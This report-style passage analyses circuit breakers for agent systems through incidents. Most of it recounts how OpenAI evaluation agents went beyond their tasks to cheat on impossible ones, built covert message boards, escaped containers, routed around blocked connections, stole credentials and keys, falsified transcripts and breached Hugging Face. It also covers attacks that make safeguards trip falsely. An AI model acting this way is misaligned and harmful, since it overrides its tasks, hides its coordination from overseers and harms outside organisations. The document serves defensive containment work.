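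The formula treats each trip separately, but the hundredth false alarm may do more harm than the first. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) says that a false alarm takes a few minutes of a security analyst's time, whereas one that interrupts ordinary users can lose their trust within a day. These figures are estimated rather than measured, but the concern is reasonable because people who stop trusting a breaker may switch it off.

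### The Microsoft Entra lockouts of April 2025

On Saturday 19 April 2025, administrators at many organisations received alerts from Microsoft Entra that their users' credentials had leaked, and the affected accounts were locked automatically. The accounts belonged to people rather than agents, but the incident is a good example of automatic revocation going wrong.

BleepingComputer's *Microsoft Entra account lockouts caused by user token logging mishap* quotes a notice in which Microsoft explained the cause to customers. On 18 April Microsoft discovered that its internal logs contained some users' short-lived refresh tokens, instead of only metadata about them. It corrected the logging and invalidated the tokens as a precaution, but this accidentally generated alerts that the users' credentials might be compromised. Microsoft had no indication that anyone had accessed the tokens without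 authorisation.

The revocation was therefore deliberate, and on its own it would only have made people sign in again. But Entra's risk detection wrongly treated the clean-up as evidence of a leak, which led to a second automatic response, the lockouts.

Many administrators instead blamed a new application called MACE Credential Revocation, which had appeared in their systems just before the alerts. *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (Office 365 for IT Pros, 2025) describes a log in which the application appeared at 05:00:42 UTC on 19 April and revoked the author's tokens at 05:01. Microsoft's notice does not mention the application and dates the alerts to 20 April. That date is probably an error, since BleepingComputer also places the lockouts on Saturday 19 April.

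The scale is uncertain because the notice does not give the number of locked accounts and states only that the logging affected a "small percentage of users". BleepingComputer quotes one administrator who lost about a third of the organisation's accounts, and a security provider that received more than 20,000 notifications about its customers. Both figures come from unverified Reddit posts. By contrast, Office 365 for IT Pros had one locked account.

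Administrators could restore an account by marking the user as safe or resetting the password. Finding out that the alarm was false took more effort. Office 365 for IT Pros found nothing about the problem on Microsoft's service health dashboard, and TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* reports that one customer heard the cause was a regional outage. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* advised administrators to check when each user's risk level had changed and clear only the accounts this incident had affected. Clearing every alert at once could also have unlocked an account that an attacker really had stolen.

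### Error rates that vendors publish

Companies that sell automatic containment publish few error rates. Microsoft claims at least 99% confidence for containment actions by Defender, its security product for devices and accounts. It defines confidence as the precision of its detectors, so it is claiming that at most about one containment in 100 is a mistake. Microsoft bases the figure on its own production data and its own classification of which detections were correct.

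A precision of 99% is hard to reach when compromised sessions are rare. If one session in 10,000 is compromised and the detector catches 95% of those, it can flag only about one healthy session in a million. Defender gets closer to this by combining signals from devices, email, identities and applications into a single incident before it acts. But precision does not measure how many attacks Defender fails to stop because the evidence is too weak, or how many healthy accounts it cuts off in a year.

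SecureIQLab's *MSFT XDR CyberRisk Validation Report* (2024) gave the same product 100% for resistance to false positives. The test used a selected set of harmless activity, so the score provides little evidence of how the product would handle rare events at a real company. Faulty internal maintenance, like the kind that caused the Entra lockouts, would be hard to include in such a test.

### Trips that cause further trips

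At the support desk, a false alarm could isolate the reading agent while the orchestrator keeps sending it tickets. Each attempt fails, which raises the orchestrator's error rate far above its baseline and causes a second breaker to cut off the orchestrator. The whole desk then stops, although every agent is healthy.

If each false trip causes *m* more on average, the total is 1/(1 − *m*) times the original number, the same formula as for a spreading attack. With *m* = 0.5, the 50 daily false alarms become 100 trips. Operators can reduce *m* by having each breaker return a distinct error code when it refuses a call, so that other breakers can leave those errors out of their counts. A revocation should also never count as evidence that the credential's owner is compromised, as it seems to have done at Entra.

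Cutting off a central agent does more damage than cutting off a worker, as Shi and colleagues argue in their case against isolation, but a compromised central agent can also do more harm. Suppose halting the orchestrator costs $20,000. If *L* stays at $50,000, the threshold rises to 29%. If a compromised orchestrator could cause $500,000 in losses, the threshold is only about 4%. Central agents therefore do not always need a higher threshold, but they justify more effort to verify alarms. *MAS-Shield* (2025) similarly assigns more defensive resources to the agents that matter most in the network, because checking every step thoroughly can take more resources than the task itself.

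Another option is to restrict the component only partly. Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Boosts Security with New AI Attack Disruption Capabilities* describes containment that depends on a device's role, so that administrators can protect critical systems without cutting them off entirely. An equivalent breaker would block refund requests but let the orchestrator keep assigning tickets.

### Attackers who provoke false alarms

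An attacker may want the breaker to trip on a healthy component, because this stops the service without compromising anything. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) demonstrated a related attack on the filters that screen requests to language models. The attacker uses adversarial prompts or poisoned training data to make the filter reject legitimate requests.

Compromised agents could also discredit a healthy one. In *GroupGuard*, Tao, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested groups of five agents in which two attackers kept questioning a chosen target, whether or not it was right. The groups reached the wrong answer in 43% to 51% of cases, depending on the model. The experiments measured wrong answers, not mistaken isolation, but a breaker that relied on complaints from other agents would be vulnerable to the same tactic.

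When a few agents suddenly produce a lot of criticism, GroupGuard treats them as suspects. This could backfire if they are honest and are correctly criticising a compromised agent. GroupGuard therefore gives suspects a second test, with questions designed to make malicious agents reveal themselves, and permanently removes outgoing connections only from those that fail. Its attack detection is up to 88% accurate, so it still makes a fair number of mistakes. A breaker would need a way to restore honest agents that fail the test.

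A breaker should not halt a shared component on evidence that any outsider can produce at will. If a customer's ticket contains suspicious text, the breaker can hold that ticket and let the agent that reads tickets continue with the others. If the agent acts on instructions hidden in a ticket, that behaviour is much better evidence for tripping the breaker.

### Trying the breaker without letting it act

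In an observe-only trial, the breaker records when it would have tripped but doesn't trip. Microsoft tests Defender's detectors this way before releasing them gradually.

The trial has to be long enough to support a low false-alarm rate. If a breaker raises no false alarms in *n* healthy sessions, operators can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. At 10,000 sessions a day, they would need about three days to support a rate of one in 10,500, and 300 days to support one in a million. Even then, the trial tests the breaker only under the conditions that occurred, and three ordinary days would not include a holiday rush or an unusual maintenance job. No trial of this kind reveals cascades, because nothing actually trips.

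After the trial, operators can introduce enforcement in stages. Microsoft planned to do this with its Authenticator app in 2026. Phones with modified operating systems would first get a warning, then lose access, and finally have their work credentials wiped.

### Requiring a second signal

Suppose a second detector catches 90% of compromised sessions and wrongly flags 1% of healthy ones. If its errors are independent of the first detector's and the breaker trips only when both flag a session, false alarms fall from 50 a day to 0.5. The breaker still catches 85.5% of compromises, and about 63% of its trips respond to real compromises.

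In practice, the two detectors' errors are often related, because an unusual but legitimate workload may look suspicious to both. If the second detector also flags a fifth of the first one's false alarms, 10 false alarms a day remain and only about 8% of trips are justified. Signals from different sources, such as the identity service and the records server, are therefore better than two models that read the same messages. A second signal would probably have prevented many of the Entra lockouts. One administrator quoted by TechRadar saw no risky sign-ins or other risk detections on the locked accounts.

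Using a language model as the second check is riskier. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) tested models that reviewed security alerts and closed those they judged harmless. The models cut false alarms from about 33 a day to about 3. But they also closed a third to a half of the alerts that showed a real attack, which removed 12 to 17 of the 39 detected attacks from the analysts' queue. A breaker would be safer if it put the agent in read-only mode after the first signal and used the model's verdict only to decide whether to restrict it further.

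### Limiting the number of trips and reversing them quickly

Operators can also limit how many components the breaker may cut off without a person's approval. If each false alarm costs $500, a limit of 20 automatic trips a day keeps the loss to at most $10,000 a day, not counting knock-on effects. A 5% limit would have kept most people working at the organisation that reportedly lost a third of its accounts.

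The drawback of the limit is that a real attack may infect more agents than the limit covers. When the breaker reaches its limit, it should alert a person and put further suspects in read-only mode instead of leaving them alone. A cruder solution is to exempt important components altogether. Microsoft allows customers to exclude accounts and devices from automatic containment but advises against it, because exclusions weaken protection.

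Reversing a halt quickly reduces the cost of every false alarm. If halting an agent costs $100 an hour and recovery takes five hours, *C* is $500. Cutting recovery to half an hour lowers *C* to $50 and the threshold from 1% to 0.1%, so the breaker can act on much weaker evidence. Fast recovery conflicts somewhat with requiring two people to approve a restoration. A sensible compromise is to let one person lift a mild restriction but require two to restore an agent after a full trip.

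Defender's device isolation ends after a limited time, so a forgotten false alarm can't block a device indefinitely. For an agent that may be hostile, however, the timer should alert a person instead of restoring access.

### Failing open or closed

Operators also have to decide what happens if the breaker itself stops working. A system that fails open lets agents continue without protection, while one that fails closed stops them. The terms are confusing because an open circuit breaker blocks traffic, whereas a system that fails open allows it.

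If the desk fails closed, it stops whenever the monitor is down, so an attacker can't crash the monitor and then act freely. The argument for failing open is that monitors also fail for ordinary reasons. With failing closed, a monitor that is unavailable 0.1% of the time would stop the desk for almost nine hours a year, and an attacker who crashed the monitor could stop the desk for longer.

Whether to fail open or closed when the monitor is unavailable depends on the action. Refunds and bulk exports of customer records should fail closed, because operators may be unable to undo them. Answering questions from public help pages can fail open. For actions between these extremes, operators could also use the fallbacks that AWS recommends for a halted agent.

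### Should a person approve each trip?

A person who knows the business can immediately recognise many false alarms, such as one triggered by a burst of refunds after a product recall. But if each alarm takes 10 minutes to check, 50 false alarms a day take more than eight hours. Axelsson also expected that operators who saw mostly false alarms would soon learn to ignore all alarms, so approval may become less reliable when an alarm is real.

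Waiting for approval also gives an attack more time to spread. In the earlier example with 12 contacts an hour and a 10% chance of infection per contact, a breaker that isolates agents after five minutes keeps *R* at 0.1. If approval takes another 55 minutes, *R* rises to 1.2 and the attack can keep growing.

For a single agent, it is therefore usually better to trip the breaker first and have a person review it soon afterwards. For a system-wide halt, where a mistake is very damaging, it makes more sense to get approval first. While the operators wait for that approval, the breaker can hold all refunds and put the suspected agents in read-only mode.

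## What happened when real incidents had to be contained?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's staff had to decide several times whether to halt a group of agents that were attacking the systems around them. They left the agents running after an alert in June and restarted them within two days of a shutdown in July. The agents then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

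OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the time of most events to the minute, so readers can compare each decision with what a circuit breaker could have done at the time. The report's account of OpenAI's response has little outside confirmation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined how the agents behaved between 7 and 13 July, but not how OpenAI investigated or responded.

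### The evaluation and its package service

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran it with the usual cyber safeguards off to measure the models' full ability. Each agent worked in its own container without direct internet access. They installed software through Artifactory, a JFrog package service that OpenAI ran inside its research environment.

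The agents were compromised by their own conduct rather than by an outside attacker. They went far beyond their tasks in search of ways to cheat. Impossible tasks seem to have driven much of this behavior. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with each other.

The package service was a poor component to share because OpenAI gave all the agents the same credential for it and they could write to it, which let them communicate despite their separate containers. In May, agents in training runs began using the shared credential to leave notes there for one another, without needing to exploit a vulnerability, and the notes grew into a message board.

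Around 26 May, an internal OpenAI team noticed an agent using the board and some agents reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI does not describe any containment at that point.

### 27 June: an alert without a trip

On 26 June, agents used a vulnerability in the package service to gain administrator access and created two administrator accounts. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep, a search for services that accept network connections. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym. They also saw that the agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop.

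OpenAI could have halted the evaluation, taken the package service offline and revoked the shared credential, but it did none of these until 5 July. A mistaken halt would have delayed a test and interrupted other research that used the service, but this disruption would have been minor compared with an attacker having administrator access.

OpenAI does not explain the advice. One plausible reason is that agents in a hacking test are supposed to scan and attack things, so a port sweep looked fairly normal. But the responders had better evidence in the message board. No task required agents to pass messages through a package service, so the board alone came close to justifying tripping the circuit breaker automatically.

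Detection was fairly quick here, but the decision-making failed. About nine days passed between the first administrator access and the shutdown, eight of them after the alert. The agents first ran their own code on the service on 29 June, so tripping the circuit breaker even a day after the alert would have been early enough to prevent that.

### 5 July: a shutdown and an early restart

The agents used the package service so heavily that it crashed late on 4 July. While restoring it, responders found the unauthorised accounts and software and opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version was online by 01:16 the next morning.

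The rebuilt service blocked the known vulnerable paths and restricted the requests agents could make. New runs no longer received the shared credential. OpenAI reported the vulnerability to JFrog on 6 July and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

The isolation and revocation were reasonable, and preserving the storage kept evidence for later. The restart was the mistake, because responders had closed the route they knew about without establishing why the agents were looking for one. The agents still had impossible tasks and could still write to a package service that had other flaws.

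According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July, but this was weak evidence that the service could withstand agents that can try thousands of variations. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about a day after the evaluations resumed, agents reached a public website through a different vulnerability in the same service.

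By that afternoon they also had a new message board, where they wrote messages as folder names instead of inside files. METR notes that this required only the minimal access needed to install packages. Removing the shared credential therefore did not stop it.

Rebuilding the service also left the model unchanged. OpenAI says the agents that created the new board ran on a model it had trained while the earlier board and internet access existed. They may have learned then to look for such channels, much as a model trained on poisoned memory remains affected after operators clean the memory.

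It is unclear how much OpenAI understood about the first board at the time of the restart. Axios reports that OpenAI had cleared the board by 6 July. OpenAI writes that the board's existence was "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Both accounts could be true, since taking the old service offline would have removed the board whether or not anyone understood it. But the responders had identified the board on 27 June, so the information seems not to have passed from the on-call staff to the leaders. A note about the board in the evaluation's incident record might have led someone to check for a replacement before the restart.

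### 8 to 13 July: growth without an alarm

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these evaluations. According to METR, more than 50 found the new board within a few hours, and about 1,200 eventually used it. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

Part of this growth came from OpenAI's own schedule, as many more agents joined the board after OpenAI launched new batches on 10 and 11 July. A breaker that only blocked new launches would have kept those agents out while letting the existing runs finish. It would have been much less disruptive than a full halt, so weaker evidence could have justified it.

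The attack also shows why blocking a forbidden call is not enough. On 9 July an agent broke out of its container into its host machine, then tried to reach the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, but the agent kept running and got out through the package service instead. If the blocked connection had tripped a breaker that halted the run, that agent could not have tried another route, although other agents might have.

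On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials left in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Agents in other runs could then use them, so halting the agent that found them would no longer have contained the theft. Containing it required revoking the credentials, which only Hugging Face and the affected users could do.

### Hugging Face's response

The first confirmed breach of Hugging Face's production systems came at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, when one of its data-processing machines exposed its settings, including credentials. Those credentials were on the agents' message board 26 minutes later. Agents first ran commands on a production machine at 16:07. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one program there to having administrator access across several clusters, which are groups of machines that run as one system. They ran code on 41 production workers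 and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says staff detected the intrusion "earlier this week". They probably detected it on Monday 13 July or soon after, at least a day and a half after the breach began. A language model sorted the security alerts, and connections between several of them revealed the attack.

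Hugging Face then took steps that match the breaker actions fairly closely:

- It closed the two flaws that had let the attackers in.
- It removed the attackers' access from the affected clusters and rebuilt the compromised machines.
- It revoked and replaced the credentials it knew to be affected.
- It began replacing other secrets as a precaution.

The wider replacement was sensible because an attacker with administrator access may have read secrets without leaving a clear trace. Hugging Face also advised its users to replace their access tokens. It apologised for any disruption but did not measure it.

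Hugging Face did all of this without needing to identify the attacker. OpenAI contacted it on 17 July only as a worried customer. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files that OpenAI's agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its response. Willison, a software developer who summarised OpenAI's later conference talk, writes that OpenAI discovered its role through this exchange.

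Safeguards on commercial language models slowed the investigation of the attack by blocking requests that contained real attack commands. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own machines, and says this reduced days of analysis to hours. Operators who plan to use a language model to decide what to isolate should test it on attack records in advance.

A companion article, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), followed on 27 July with a technical timeline. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) gives its count of the attackers' actions on each day:

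| Date | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Escape and setting up remote control |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Spread through Hugging Face's clusters |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | Theft of data, keeping access, removing traces |

The agent that breached Hugging Face averaged about 320 actions an hour on 11 July. Willison (2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that language-model agents increase "the speed at which failed paths can be replaced". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that the agent rebuilt its access whenever defenders closed a path. If so, closing one path at a time works poorly against such an attacker, and operators should prepare to close every known path at once.

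It is unclear how much of the attack Hugging Face interrupted. METR found that the activity wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, but does not know why so many ended then. Hugging Face's measures may have done more to prevent a return than to stop the agents already inside.

### 19 July: five and a half hours from alert to halt

On 13 July, some of OpenAI's agents stole the key that the package service used to sign access tokens. Anyone with that key could create new administrator tokens, so revoking individual tokens would have achieved little. The agents also left a copy of the key material in a part of the service that anyone on the network could read.

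Six days later, agents running on a different internal model found the copy and used it to regain administrator access. These agents had taken no part in the theft. OpenAI should have replaced the key as soon as it was stolen, but it did not yet know about the theft.

This time a monitoring tool noticed unusual calls to an identity service. The times below are in UTC.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 July, 12:03 | The monitoring tool raises an alert |
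| 14:43 | Agents steal more tokens and use cloud credentials to read 956 stored secrets |
| 15:59 | Agents gain full control of an underlying machine |
| 16:48 | An agent creates a new administrator account |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the active ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July, 00:55 | Responders delete the new administrator account |

Five hours and 34 minutes passed between the alert and the start of the halt, and the agents did most of the listed damage in that time. The secrets they read included credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors. There is no indication that they used these to blind the monitor, but the theft is a good reason to keep a breaker's credentials outside the system it protects.

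The administrator account remained for more than seven hours after the halt began. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts in all, ended six programs the agents had started, and disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages.

OpenAI also blocked ExploitGym from starting again and at first denied all outgoing connections from these research workloads. It later removed the package service from them, instead of rebuilding and restoring it as it had on 6 July. Agents had created public entry points into OpenAI's cloud environment, so responders blocked the creation of new ones. Isolation is unreliable if the isolated component can open new channels.

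Halting the model took longer than halting the evaluation. By 23 July OpenAI had reportedly shut down all work involving the family of models behind the attack. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and the models derived from it. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the family, which was still running with little traffic. The ten days between the first halt and the last show why operators need a complete list of running copies before an incident.

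### What an earlier trip might have prevented

The records show what happened after each decision, but not what would have happened if the decision had been different. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The table compares four possible circuit-breaker trips with the first confirmed breach of Hugging Face, at 04:38 on 11 July.

| Possible trip | Time before the breach | What it might have prevented | Main uncertainty |
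|---|---|---|---|
| Halt after the port-sweep alert, 27 June | Two weeks | Most of the first takeover and the outage of 4 July | A restart with the same unknown flaws could have led to the same breach |
| No restart on 7 July | Three to four days | The July attack as it happened | How long the pause would have needed to last |
| Halt at the first outside contact, 8 July | About 76 hours | Most of the new board's growth | Whether OpenAI could detect the contact immediately |
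| Halt when agents shared the 14 credentials, 10 July | About 19 hours | Their use by OpenAI's agents | Somebody had to be watching the board |

Delaying the restart is the strongest case, because without these evaluation runs there would have been no agents to carry out this attack. It required only a stricter rule for returning a component to service, not better detection. Before restarting, OpenAI needed to either remove the agents' write access to the service or replace the service, and then test the result with hostile agents.

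A halt on 27 June would almost certainly have reduced the damage inside OpenAI, because the agents kept administrator access for eight more days. Whether it would have protected Hugging Face depends on the investigation that followed. If OpenAI had patched the same vulnerability and restarted two days later, the agents might have found another sooner.

Agents stole the key to Hugging Face's virtual private network (VPN), which gives remote machines access to the internal network, at 20:18 on 11 July. They used it to enrol an outside machine at 22:59 the next day and downloaded private source code about two hours later. Hugging Face, too, might have prevented the download by revoking the key in the 27 hours before the agents used it, though agents with so much other access could have found another way.

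Almost no realistic circuit breaker would have protected the credentials that reached the message board within 26 minutes. In that time, Hugging Face would have had to notice that a single machine had disclosed its settings, then revoke every credential in them. But the agents did not run commands on production machines for another 11 hours, so even a slow response that Saturday morning could have limited the breach considerably.

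### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's most important change is that it now expects teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. Responders left the agents running on 27 June because they were unsure, but under the new rule the same evidence should lead them to pause the agents.

The alerts come from monitors that check a model's tool calls and its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before acting. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitors finding something, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If OpenAI had met both limits on 19 July, starting from the 12:03 alert, the pause would have come by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the 956 secrets.

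This is still mostly a manual stop. OpenAI says it is working on a system that automatically ends an evaluation when nobody responds to an alert in time, which would be a full circuit breaker. It is also building tools to halt every run of a given evaluation, agent type or workload, and adding decoys to detect intruders.

OpenAI's new escalation plan will define which behaviours require a response, including unauthorised coordination between agents or between separate runs. It will also define who may pause an activity and who must approve resuming it. These rules address the failures of 27 June and 7 July more directly than better monitoring would, because OpenAI already had evidence of serious trouble on both occasions.

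OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly. But OpenAI made the estimate after studying the incident, and an attack is easier to recognise once you know what it looks like. OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate. With tens of thousands of agents, even a low rate could cause enough pauses to make research very slow.

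The records such a monitor reads may not be fully reliable either. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, by making one command look like another. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile completely, though METR describes all the falsification as small in scale. OpenAI also plans more monitoring of machines, networks and identity services, which provides evidence that should be harder for agents to alter.

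### Salesloft Drift: revoking every customer's tokens

The previous year, an attacker stole the OAuth tokens that many businesses used to connect Drift, an AI chat assistant sold by Salesloft, to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. Companies revoked access before they knew which parts were affected.

According to Google's threat intelligence team, the attacker used the tokens to copy data from Salesforce accounts, starting as early as 8 August 2025 and continuing until at least 18 August. The attacker then searched the data for passwords and cloud keys. Google estimated that the theft may have affected more than 700 organisations.

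On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active access and refresh token for Drift's connection to Salesforce. Salesforce also removed Drift from its app marketplace. Revoking every token meant that nobody had to work out first which ones the attacker held, and it protected customers whose tokens an investigation might have missed. Unaffected customers also lost the connection.

The revocation came 12 days after the first known theft and two days after the last, so it probably prevented further thefts more than it interrupted one in progress. It also could not disable passwords and keys that the attacker had found in the copied records, so the organisations that owned them had to replace them separately.

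Revoking every Salesforce token was not enough. Google found that the attacker had also stolen tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. On 28 August, Google advised Drift's customers to treat every token connected to the product as compromised. It revoked the affected email tokens and disabled Drift's connection to Workspace.

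Salesforce then disabled its connections to all of Salesloft's products. It restored all of them except Drift's on 7 September, so legitimate users of the other products went without the connection for about ten days. Drift, which Salesloft had taken offline on 5 September, stayed disconnected.

OpenAI's revocation on 5 July was also broad, since it covered all the agents that shared the credential. The clearest difference is that OpenAI put the agents back to work after two days because it thought it had found the problem, while Salesforce kept Drift disconnected during the investigation and restored Salesloft's other products first. Salesforce's approach caused more disruption for legitimate users, but it did not depend on the first diagnosis being complete, and in both incidents the first diagnosis was incomplete.
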